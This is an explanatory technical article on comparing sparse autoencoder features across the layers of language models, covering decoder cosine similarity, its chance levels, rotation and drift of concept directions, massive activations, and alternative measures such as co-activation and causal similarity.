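# Comparing sparse autoencoder features across the layers of a language model

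## Residual streams, sparse autoencoders and the matching problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break a language model's internal activations into parts a person can interpret. It describes the activation vector at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of thousands, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic, word or grammatical pattern. Most SAEs cover a single layer, so a researcher with one for each layer of a large model has dozens of separate lists, with no indication of which entry at layer 12 matches which entry at layer 20. Comparing features across layers means finding those matches. The quickest method is to compute the cosine similarity between two learned directions, and the main difficulty is knowing how far to trust that number.

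### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

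h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the vector that enters layer l. The attention block takes h(l) as input, and the MLP block takes h(l) plus the attention output. Vectors must have the same dimension to be added, so the residual stream has the same dimension d at every layer. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, d is 512, and in Google's Gemma 2 2B it is 2,304. This shared dimension makes it possible to take the cosine between a direction at layer 5 and a direction at layer 20.

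The additive form also gives a reason to expect the comparison to work. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the equation repeatedly in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and find that the stream at any layer equals the original token embedding plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added up to that point. If a block at layer 5 adds a vector that stands for "this text is in French" and no later block changes it, the same vector is still present at layer 20. But later blocks may well cancel the vector or rotate the concept into a new direction, so a given direction may not mean the same thing at both layers, even though the stream has the same length at each. The equation also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block uses it. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, most of this step folds into the neighbouring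 weights and the rest amounts to multiplication by a single number.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The individual coordinates of the residual stream are hard to interpret because one coordinate often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using a different direction for each concept and allowing the directions to overlap somewhat. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

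Write x for the activation vector at the chosen layer. The SAE has M features, with M much larger than d, and feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder vector vᵢ. The SAE first computes a score for each feature:

aᵢ = eᵢ · x + bᵢ

It then converts the scores into activations zᵢ, which are never negative and mostly zero, and rebuilds the original vector from them, with a fixed offset c:

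x̂ = Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ + c

SAE designs differ mainly in how they turn scores into activations and in what keeps most activations at zero.

| Design | Activation of feature i | Source of sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | aᵢ if positive, otherwise 0 | a penalty on the sum of all activations (L1) |
| JumpReLU | aᵢ if above a learned threshold θᵢ, otherwise 0 | a penalty on the number of active features (L0) |
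| TopK | aᵢ if among the K largest scores, otherwise 0 | the fixed number K |

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the penalty, where there is one:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · penalty

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The L1 penalty also shrinks every activation, so a feature can be weakly active even when its concept is plainly present. This side effect helped push researchers towards the newer designs. An SAE could also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all its activations and doubling the length of all its decoder vectors. To prevent this, training usually holds every decoder vector at length one, so a decoder vector carries information only in its direction.

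A feature's encoder vector, together with the bias and the threshold, determines when the feature is active, and its decoder vector is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction when active. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used one vector for both purposes, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature and the direction that defines it to be the same or nearly the same. Current SAEs generally use separate vectors. In Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of SAEs, each encoder vector starts as a copy of its decoder vector, and training then adjusts the two independently.

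In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a feature as its encoder and decoder vectors together, whereas earlier work usually identified it with the decoder vector alone. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B show why the difference can matter. They compared encoder vectors with the model's input token embeddings, and decoder vectors with the weights that produce its output tokens, and counted how many features picked out a coherent cluster of tokens. In the first layers, a large share of encoder vectors passed this test, but almost no decoder vectors did. The encoder share became negligible about a third of the way through the model, and by the final layer over half of the decoder vectors passed. In the Gemma 2 models, the two sides gave similar curves. Liu and Deng attribute this to the models' use of one embedding matrix for input and output, and to the close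 alignment of encoder and decoder vectors in those SAEs.

Researchers often say that a feature "writes" its decoder vector into the residual stream. This is shorthand, since the model runs without the SAE, but it becomes literal when researchers intervene. To ablate feature i, they subtract zᵢvᵢ from the residual stream and run the later layers on the result. To steer with the feature, they add a multiple of vᵢ.

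A feature is also distinct from the concept it stands for. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as one of the numbers used to represent an input, and a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have, such as being about cats. To link the two, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate the feature most strongly and proposes a description.

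### Why each layer has its own dictionary

The decoder vectors of one SAE make up its dictionary. Each layer usually gets its own dictionary, because the training loss is computed on activations from one place in the model, and activations differ a good deal from place to place. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, report that the typical length of activation vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so they rescale each set before training on it. Concepts can also strengthen or weaken with depth. In Pythia-160M, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, found that a feature for visual media terms was strongest in the early layers and then faded, while one for expressions of time grew stronger with depth. Some dictionaries, such as those of crosscoders, span several layers, but they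 take much more compute to train.

Few research groups train full sets of SAEs themselves, and most cross-layer work can use public suites. Gemma Scope covers Google's Gemma 2 models with JumpReLU SAEs, and Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B with TopK SAEs. Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs in every layer for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 and about 256,000 features at each of these sites, and with up to a million for the residual stream at four selected depths. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports a total of more than a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data. Anyone can browse the features on the website Neuronpedia.

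### The matching problem

Given a feature in the SAE at layer A, the matching problem is to find its counterpart in the SAE at layer B, if it has one. Features can't be matched by number, because each training run assigns the numbers arbitrarily.

Matching features across layers would help researchers follow a concept through the model and see where it first appears and how long it lasts. It would also help them simplify circuits, the diagrams they draw of the components that together produce a given output. If features at ten successive layers all stand for the same thing, a circuit may show ten nodes where one would do. McDougall and colleagues pooled features from single-layer SAEs to initialize a multi-layer dictionary, and found they were choosing features on different layers that "represented more or less the same concept". Matching also matters for steering. Peng and colleagues recall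 a chatbot that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in every response after Anthropic manipulated a single "Golden Gate Bridge" direction. To test whether the same method works better a few layers earlier, a researcher would first have to find the bridge feature there.

Calling two features "counterparts" can mean that they point in the same direction, that they represent the same concept, or that the earlier one causes the later one to activate. Any one of these can be true without the others. Cunningham and colleagues started from a layer-5 feature that is active on tokens inside parentheses and searched the previous layers for features that cause it to activate. A feature for the opening parenthesis would be a plausible cause, but it represents a different concept and may point in a different direction. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem whether there are persistent features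 that one can "match up" across adjacent layers.

### Decoder cosine and its chance level

The quickest test addresses only direction. If vᵢ is a decoder vector at layer A and wⱼ a decoder vector at layer B, their decoder cosine is

cos(vᵢ, wⱼ) = (vᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for identical ones. Much of its appeal is that a single matrix multiplication gives the value for every pair of features, without running the model on any text. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that it does not test whether the two features are active on the same tokens, whether one changes the other, or whether the relation depends on what was already in the residual stream.

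Turning cosines into matches requires a rule and a threshold. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares SAE dictionaries in a study of models with some weights removed, uses three rules. The loosest accepts a feature's best match in the other dictionary if the cosine clears the threshold. A greedy one-to-one rule pairs the most similar features first and uses each feature only once. The study relies mainly on the third rule, mutual nearest neighbours, because it is the most conservative: each feature must be the other's best match. The study's main threshold is 0.7, but it also reports results for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. Droste and colleagues use 0.4 and 0.7 as reference points.

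Whether a cosine of 0.4 is high depends on the cosines between unrelated vectors. If two random unit vectors in d dimensions are rotated together so that the first lies along one axis, their cosine is one coordinate of the second. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. At d = 2,304, as in Gemma 2 2B, the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02. A nearest-neighbour search picks the best of many candidates, so it finds higher cosines by chance. Among 16,384 random vectors, the closest to a given vector has a cosine of 0.08 to 0.09, about four standard deviations above the mean. The highest cosine among all 268 million pairs from two such dictionaries would be only about 0.12. Chance cosines are higher in smaller models such as Pythia-70M, where d = 512, the standard deviation is 0.044 and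 the best of 16,384 reaches nearly 0.18. The same cosine is therefore weaker evidence in Pythia-70M than in Gemma 2 2B.

A nearest neighbour at 0.3 in Gemma 2 2B is thus more than fourteen standard deviations from zero, which rules out chance overlap between random directions but doesn't show that the two vectors represent the same feature. The square of the cosine gives a better sense of the overlap, because it is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. That share is 9 percent at a cosine of 0.3 and 49 percent at 0.7. Features for similar concepts could easily overlap that much. Cunningham and colleagues found several features in one dictionary that respond to apostrophes, including one for contractions like "I'll" and one for those like "don't", and such features may well share part of their direction. Random vectors are also a lenient baseline. SAE training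 fits decoder vectors to activations that vary more along some directions than others, so even unrelated features are likely to overlap more than random vectors do. Cosines between mismatched features from the same two SAEs would be a fairer baseline.

### Splitting and absorption

A low cosine similarity can also mislead, because two SAEs may divide the same concepts differently. In feature splitting, a wider SAE has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature active on "bank" in both its financial and geographical senses splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks.

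Suppose the SAE at layer A has one broad feature where the SAE at layer B has two narrow ones. If the narrow features' decoder vectors are perpendicular and the broad feature's vector points midway between them, its cosine with each is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A four-way split of the same kind would lower the cosine to 0.5. In this idealised case the model's representation is the same at both layers, but even a two-way split lowers the best match to the usual threshold. A one-to-one matching rule would also pair the broad feature with only one of the narrow ones and leave the other unmatched.

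In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs where a more specific feature does. Barez and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on the word "short". Every instance of "short" starts with S, so the SAE can use one fewer active feature by adding some of the "starts with S" direction to the decoder vector of its "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. If this happens at layer A but not at layer B, the two "short" features have different decoder vectors, and the two "starts with S" features activate on different words.

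Choosing SAEs of the same width and sparsity at both layers, which Gemma Scope 2 makes easy, should reduce these mismatches but will not remove them. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data with only the random seed changed, often fewer than half of its features stay the same. Some failures to match across layers must therefore come from the SAEs rather than from the model.

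## How activations change from layer to layer

Retraining noise explains some failed matches between layers, but others would occur even with a perfect SAE at every layer, because the model changes its activations from layer to layer. All the layers share one coordinate system, but the direction that represents a concept can change between them, so the French feature at layer 5 may point in quite a different direction from the one at layer 20.

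### One coordinate system for the whole model

One reason to compare raw directions across layers is the skip connection, which carries h(l) past each block so that the block's output can be added to it. The skip connection is the identity map, so a vector that no later block alters keeps its coordinates. Without it, each layer would compute a new vector from the previous one, and coordinate 7 at layer 20 would have no particular relation to coordinate 7 at layer 5.

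The axes themselves are still arbitrary, which raises the worry that cosines are arbitrary too. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, worked out how much freedom there is while developing a method for shrinking models. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation (possibly combined with a reflection) that preserves all lengths and angles. Replace h(l) with Qh(l) at every layer. To compensate, change the weights W_in that take the stream as input and the weights W_out that produce a block's output:

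W_in → W_in Qᵀ

W_out → Q W_out

Each block now undoes the rotation on the way in and reapplies it on the way out. The embedding and final output matrices need the same adjustment. RMSNorm, the normalisation step in many current models, in effect divides a vector by its length, so the rotation can come before or after it. The rotated model gives exactly the same outputs as the original, a property that Ashkboos and colleagues call computational invariance. The choice of axes is therefore arbitrary. Decoder vectors rotate along with the activations, and since (Qv) · (Qw) = v · w, every cross-layer cosine stays the same.

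Some models use LayerNorm instead, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out one direction, the vector of all ones, which breaks the symmetry. Ashkboos and colleagues restore it by moving the subtraction into the preceding output weights and the learned scales into the following input weights. This leaves plain RMSNorm without changing the model's outputs.

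The normalisation step also rules out less restricted changes of coordinates. Stretching one axis by the same factor at every layer would preserve the skip connection, but it would change the lengths of different vectors by different amounts, so the blocks would receive different inputs. In general, only a rotation, a reflection or a uniform rescaling preserves the model's function, and none of these changes the cosine between two vectors.

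Giving each layer its own rotation is not a symmetry of this kind. If h′(l) = Qₗh(l), the update becomes

h′(l+1) = Qₗ₊₁Qₗᵀ h′(l) + Qₗ₊₁(attention output + MLP output)

The matrix in front of h′(l) is the identity only when the two rotations are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues had planned to derive one rotation from the activations and use it everywhere, but the signals at different blocks were "not aligned". They instead used a separate rotation for each block, which required an extra matrix in every skip connection. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so a researcher can't dismiss a low cross-layer cosine as an accident of coordinates. If a concept has a new direction at layer 20, some block added the difference to the stream.

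Two separately trained models have no skip connection between them, and nothing else aligns their axes. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random seeds and found the rotation R that best mapped one copy's activations onto another's. Its distance from the identity, ‖R − I‖, was within 0.1 percent of √(2d) = 32, the value for a random rotation. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would, but applying R first brought the explained variance back to between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann also reports mean best-match cosine similarities above 0.9 between the decoder vectors of SAEs from different copies. That is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, because decoder vectors should rotate with the activations they reconstruct.

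The rotation between adjacent layers of a model is much closer to the identity than an unrelated rotation is. For 12-layer models with d = 768, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) estimates a distance of about 13.9, compared with 39 for unrelated rotations.

### What changes with depth

The most obvious change is that activation vectors get longer. In Oskin's models the typical vector grew 1.59-fold between layers 1 and 6 and 1.74-fold between layers 8 and 11. This growth affects the model's computation even though it doesn't change cosine similarity. Each block first normalises the residual stream, so a French vector that stayed the same from layer 8 to layer 11 would have only 57 percent of its earlier weight in the block's input. SAE thresholds also depend on length, so some matching methods fold each feature's threshold into its weights before comparing layers.

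The mean and the covariance also change. The covariance describes how far activations vary along each direction, and one way to summarise it is the participation ratio, computed from its eigenvalues λᵢ:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The participation ratio (PR) equals the number of dimensions, d, when activations vary equally in all directions, and 1 when they vary along a single line. Oskin found that it fell to about ten in the middle of the network and rose to seventy or more at the final layer, out of a possible 768. This affects how large a cosine can be expected by chance. The cosine between two unrelated random vectors with the same uneven spread as the activations has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√PR. This is about 0.32 when the participation ratio is ten, compared with 0.036 for vectors spread evenly over 768 dimensions. Decoder vectors probably fall between these two cases, since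 many of them represent rare concepts that add little to the variance. A cosine of 0.4 could therefore be strong evidence that two features are related at one pair of layers and weak evidence at another.

The directions that later blocks use can also change, not just the directions that carry concepts, because each block has its own input weights. A French vector may stay in the stream long after the last block that responds to it, so the cosine is 1 even though the vector no longer has any effect. Later blocks may also read French from a new direction, which leaves the concept fully usable even though the cosine is near 0.

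Researchers sometimes describe these changes by saying that each layer has its own activation manifold. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved, and a layer's activation manifold is the lower-dimensional set of vectors that occur there when the model processes text. Saying that two layers have different manifolds is a stronger claim than saying they have different distributions. Two distributions can differ in how often each vector occurs and still cover the same surface, for instance if the later layer pushes most vectors towards the surface's edges. Different manifolds differ in shape or position, so some vectors that are normal at layer 5 never occur at layer 20. Adding a layer-5 decoder vector at layer 20 may then put the model in a state it never reaches by itself.

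Curvature causes a further problem, because on a curved surface the direction that means "more of this concept" depends on the starting point. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) cites findings of curved manifolds for character counting in early layers of language models and circular representations of temporal concepts. Suppose a model places the months of the year around a circle, and the circle is the same in layers A and B. An SAE can cover it with four features at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with at most two active at once. Another SAE could do equally well with features at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. If the two layers' SAEs learn these different solutions, each feature's best match in the other layer has a cosine similarity of 0.71, even though the model represents the months identically in both layers.

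The manifold is an idealisation, because real activations vary at least a little in nearly every direction. The participation ratio can't confirm that activations lie on a curved surface, because it measures only flat dimensions. For example, a circle is one-dimensional but has a participation ratio of two.

### A swap of two coordinates

A small example shows how a moving concept can defeat decoder cosine completely. Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, and at layer A the first stands for French and the second for code. A block takes in the vector (h₁, h₂) and adds

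(h₂ − h₁, h₁ − h₂)

The sum is (h₂, h₁), so the block has swapped the coordinates. French moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and code moves the other way. The swap loses no information, and later blocks can use both concepts as long as their weights take French from the second coordinate.

Perfect SAEs at the two layers would each have one feature for French and one for code. The decoder cosine would be 0 between the two French features, but 1 between the French feature at either layer and the code feature at the other. Mutual-nearest-neighbour matching would therefore produce two wrong pairs, and no threshold could remove them because both have the highest possible score.

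A milder change, such as a 60-degree rotation of the plane, can also cause trouble. The rotation moves French to (0.5, 0.87) and code to (−0.87, 0.5).

| Change between layers A and B | French to French | French at A to code at B | Code at A to French at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60-degree rotation | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| Swap | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each true match now scores 0.5, but code at layer A scores 0.87 with French at layer B, so the mutual-nearest-neighbour rule wrongly pairs them and finds no other pairs. With thousands of dimensions, a concept may well turn towards a direction that no other feature uses. The true match would then still be the nearest neighbour at 0.5, and whether it was accepted would depend on the threshold. It would pass at 0.4 but not at 0.7, the two reference values that Droste and colleagues use.

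With a skip connection, a block's output is added to the vector it receives, so a large turn in a single layer requires a large addition. To turn a unit vector through an angle θ without changing its length, a block must add a vector of length 2 sin(θ/2). This length is 0.5 for a turn of 29 degrees, 1 for 60 degrees and 1.41 for 90 degrees. A model can make the same turn with a small addition at each of ten layers. This is a reason to expect a concept's direction to have high cosine similarity between neighbouring layers and much lower similarity between distant layers, even if the concept is present throughout.

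### Shared coordinates and massive activations

Cosine similarity can also be misleadingly high. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, only because they share a large first coordinate. Removing that coordinate lowers the cosine to 0. If the first coordinate has the same value for almost every input, it doesn't help identify which concept is present, and all the useful information is in the other coordinates, which barely affect the cosine.

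In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They count an entry as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive entries in this model appeared only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They emerged abruptly at layer 2 and kept nearly the same values until layer 30.

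Sun and colleagues then set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2. The model could no longer predict text, and its average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Replacing the activations with their average values left performance almost unchanged, so the model depends on them but uses them as constants.

Suppose a first-token vector in LLaMA2-7B has one entry of 2,622 and its other 4,095 coordinates have a typical size of 0.4, which gives them a combined length of about 26. Two such vectors from different layers would have a cosine of about 0.9999 even if everything except the massive entry were unrelated. The entry appears suddenly at layer 2, so comparing vectors from before and after that layer would give a cosine close to 0 even if the rest of the vector had not changed. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao,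 Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this jump to a single coordinate in the input of one MLP block. When that coordinate's value is extreme enough, the block's output reduces to a mixture of a few columns of its output weights, and those columns are already lopsided in the same way.

Massive activations should affect relatively few SAE features, since they occur at very few tokens. A feature for the first token of a text is the most likely to be affected. Its decoder vector would consist mostly of the massive coordinates, so it would appear to persist through all the middle layers whatever else had changed. Features for ordinary words are more likely to be affected by coordinates that are moderately large on many tokens. Sun and colleagues identified 10 of these outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which coincided with the massive ones. Recomputing the cosine without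 the few largest coordinates is a simple safeguard. If a match drops from 0.9 to 0.2, it was probably due to a shared constant.

### How far concept directions drift

Researchers have mostly measured drift in probe or steering directions, which they compute from labelled text, rather than in SAE decoder vectors. They usually collect texts with and without a concept, average each group's activations at one layer, and take the difference between the two averages. Repeating this at every layer gives one direction per layer, and researchers can then compare these directions by cosine similarity.

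The largest such study, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), covers 29 base models and 17 concepts, including negation, sarcasm and urgency. It uses about 250 matched pairs of sentences for each concept. At each layer, Henry measures how well the two groups of sentences separate by dividing the distance between their average activations by the spread within each group. This score usually rises and falls several times with depth, and Henry cuts the network into segments at the low points, giving an average of 2.2 segments per concept and model. The main measure is the absolute cosine between the concept's directions at the first and last layers of a segment.

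The cosine similarity averaged 0.285 over the 493 combinations of concept and model, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5 percent of them. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.10 in GPT-2 to 0.49 in Qwen2.5-3B. These values are far above chance, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of under 0.02, but they are well below the 0.7 that many researchers would require for a match. They also cover one segment at a time, not the whole depth of the model.

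Some of the disagreement could come from noisy estimates, so Henry ran a split-half control. He divided the sentence pairs into two halves, computed a direction from each half at the same layer, and compared the two. The average cosine in seven models was 0.970, so sampling noise alone lowers the cosine very little. Henry acknowledges that he ran the control at the layer where the concept separates best, whereas the first layer of a segment has a weaker signal and a noisier direction. A control at that layer would probably give a lower cosine and narrow the gap, though the cosine would have to be much lower to close it. In an eighth model, Gemma 2 2B, the control reached only 0.760, so its drift measurements are less reliable.

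The figure of 0.285 also depends on where the segments begin and end. Longer segments show lower agreement, with a correlation of −0.53 between agreement and the number of layers spanned, so dividing the same model into shorter segments would show less drift. Counting every segment equally, instead of averaging within each combination first, raises the mean to 0.342. The sharpest turn between two adjacent layers is a more reliable measure because it hardly depends on segment length. Henry reports an average of 0.380 for this turn, measured as one minus the cosine, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.62 between neighbouring layers at the point of fastest change. However, taking absolute values can understate drift, since a complete reversal would count as no movement.

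A probe direction can drift between layers even when the original component stays fixed. Suppose the French direction at layer 5 is u, every later layer keeps u unchanged, and the blocks gradually add a perpendicular vector that also distinguishes French from other text. Once the added vector is about 3.4 times as long as u, the cosine between the difference of averages at layer 5 and the one at the later layer has fallen to 0.285. An SAE at the later layer could still contain a feature pointing along u, with a decoder cosine of 1, and another feature for the new component. Probe drift is therefore a reason to distrust cosine between distant layers, but it does not measure how far SAE features drift.

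Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measured the angles between directions built by different methods at the same layer. They used nine methods in four chat models with seven to eight billion parameters. Most of the methods took the difference between two average activations at the last token of the prompt. The pair of method families being compared explained 60 percent of the variation in the cosines between directions, and layer depth explained only 4.5 percent, so the angles depended little on the layer. This doesn't rule out drift, because the angles would also stay the same if all the directions turned together from one layer to the next.

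Some steering directions stay similar over many layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors for different kinds of cue in a prompt, each taken from the layer selected for it. In Gemma 3 12B, three of the four vectors had pairwise cosines between 0.49 and 0.82, even though they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. The vectors that failed to align all came from layers 1 to 7, both in this comparison and in a similar one across datasets. A large shared coordinate could inflate cosines like these, so the result would be stronger if it held after removing the dominant coordinates. Even if the cosines were inflated, the difference between early and later layers would still need an explanation.

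There is less direct evidence on SAE decoder vectors. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) starts from one influential feature at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B and finds the most similar decoder vector at each of the other layers. Adjacent layers contained close matches, and similarity generally declined with distance, as did the effect of steering with the matched features. Adding the original layer-28 vector at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28, as would happen if the skip connection carried the vector forward and the blocks in between left it mostly unchanged. However, this result covers only one feature, and picking the vector with the highest cosine similarity at each layer does not show that it represents the same concept.

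### Rotation and new content between layers

If the directions of all concepts rotated together, a researcher could estimate the rotation once and undo it before computing cosines. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis tests how well that would work. Each row of a matrix X holds a token's activations at one layer, and the same row of Y holds that token's activations at a later layer. The method finds the rotation R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖. The solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY.

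Oskin trained nine 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters each and analysed the five that trained successfully. He fitted a rotation to about 250,000 token activations at adjacent layers, without using any information about concepts, and then applied it to a set of concept directions. The rotation predicted their positions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for the assumption that they had not moved. The average turn was about 29 degrees per layer, a cosine of 0.87. If successive turns are unrelated, cosines multiply on average, so the cosine falls to 0.76 after two layers and 0.34 after eight. A small and largely shared turn at each layer could therefore by itself push true matches below the usual thresholds.

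Over longer spans of layers, a rotation describes the change in the full activations less well. Between layers 8 and 11, the best single rotation captured only 38 percent of the change, and Oskin classed 64 percent of the later state as new content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply. Between layers 1 and 6, the figures were 33 and 81 percent. These results are compatible with the rigid rotation of the concept directions, because those directions can rotate together while the blocks add much other content. For SAE matching, the results suggest that a fitted map between layers can recover many features that have moved, but that a large share of later features may have no earlier counterpart. Oskin's models are all small and have the same architecture, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

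A second approach is to measure how each layer transforms small changes. The Jacobian J of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of h(l+1) with respect to h(l), so a small change δ before the layer becomes Jδ after it. If the blocks added nothing, J would be the identity and every direction would pass through unchanged. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for 1,000 text samples at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B.

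One of their measures compares the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions those changes are sent to. It equals 1 if the two sets coincide and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama it rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to about 0.70 at layer 29, so early layers send the changes they amplify most into nearly unrelated directions, while late layers mostly keep them in the same directions. Fernando and Guitchounts found that this trend comes from the identity part of the Jacobian, because the share contributed by the blocks shrinks with depth while the blocks' own transformation stays far from symmetric throughout. They also report that about 98 percent of the Jacobians' eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each indicating a rotation in some plane. A random matrix of Llama's size would have about 99 percent, so little can be concluded from that figure alone.

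Training produces much of the turning in the early layers. In OLMo, which has public checkpoints from the whole training run, the average of the same measure fell between the untrained network and the end of pretraining from 0.64 to 0.43 in the early layers and from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle ones, but only from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late ones. Two of the drift studies fit this pattern. The steering vectors that matched nothing came from the first seven layers, and Henry found that a concept's direction changes less from one segment to the next deeper in the network, with the average cosine rising from 0.81 at the first boundary to 0.91 at the fourth. A raw decoder cosine is therefore likely to be more reliable between two late layers than between two early ones the same distance apart.

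Differences between directions can disappear over many layers. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to follow a small change from the start of Llama to the end. Of 4,096 possible directions, the equivalent of about seven remained. Two early features with perpendicular decoder vectors may therefore have late effects that point in almost the same direction, in which case we could not tell from those effects which feature was active.

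However, Jacobians describe small changes, and switching a concept on or off can be a large one. Oskin compared the average Jacobian of a layer's added output with the linear map that best predicts that output from real activations, and their cosine similarity was only 0.44. Jacobians are best for showing where in a network directions turn most, but a map fitted to real activations is better for tracing a particular feature from layer to layer.

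## What a decoder direction leaves out, even within one layer

Even when two SAEs are trained on the same layer, with no block between them to rotate or add to the activations, comparing their decoder vectors isn't enough to tell whether two features are the same. One reason is that a decoder vector gives only the direction a feature adds, not which tokens the feature is active on or what later layers do with the addition. The other is that SAE training doesn't reliably find the same features twice.

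### Three ways to compare two features

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) defines three measures of similarity between features from two SAEs at the same layer. Feature i of one SAE has activation zᵢ and decoder vector vᵢ, and feature j of the other has activation yⱼ and decoder vector wⱼ. Both decoder vectors have length one, and E[·] is the average over all tokens in a text corpus.

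Decoder similarity is the decoder cosine:

s_dec = vᵢ · wⱼ

Activation similarity, or co-activation, is a normalised mean product:

ρ = E[zᵢyⱼ] / √(E[zᵢ²] E[yⱼ²])

Causal similarity compares the effects of ablating each feature. Let F be the function that turns the activation vector x at this layer into the model's output, such as its scores for the next token. Ablating feature i changes the output by

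δᵢ = F(x − zᵢvᵢ) − F(x)

and the causal similarity is

s_caus = E[δᵢ · δⱼ] / √(E‖δᵢ‖² E‖δⱼ‖²)

All three measures are cosines. Decoder similarity compares two vectors of d numbers, co-activation compares two much longer lists with one activation per token, and causal similarity compares two lists with one output change per token. Activations are never negative, so co-activation runs from 0 to 1, while the other two can go down to −1.

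Co-activation has its own chance level. If two features are active independently, each on a share p of tokens and always at the same strength, their co-activation is exactly p. For features active on 0.4 percent of tokens, chance is 0.004, so a value of 0.1 is well above it. Features active on half of all tokens reach 0.5 by chance. Subtracting each feature's mean first removes this effect and turns the measure into an ordinary correlation. Unlike decoder cosine, co-activation also depends on the text. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the activation patterns of five SAEs disagreed about 2.6 percent more on stories about family than on stories about animals. Tests with ten seeds in three larger models showed no clear difference.

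### The same direction on different tokens

Decoder cosine and co-activation don't constrain each other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that either can be 1 while the other is 0, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. Two small examples are enough to show this.

Suppose every activation vector is a multiple of one unit vector, x = s·u₁, and the text is partly French and partly English. An SAE could have two features with the same decoder vector u₁, one with activation s on French tokens and 0 on English tokens, and the other with activation s on English tokens and 0 on French tokens. At every token, one of them contributes s·u₁, so the reconstruction is perfect. The decoder cosine between the two features is 1, but they are never active on the same token, so their co-activation is 0.

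The published proof splits the tokens by whether s is above 2, but any two sets without overlap will do. A real encoder does need some way to tell the sets apart, and s·u₁ alone doesn't give it one. Real activations have other components, though. Suppose x also contains m·u₂ on French tokens and −m·u₂ on English tokens, where u₂ is perpendicular to u₁ and m is larger than s/2. A feature with encoder vector u₁ + u₂ and bias −m gets these scores:

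French: s + m − m = s

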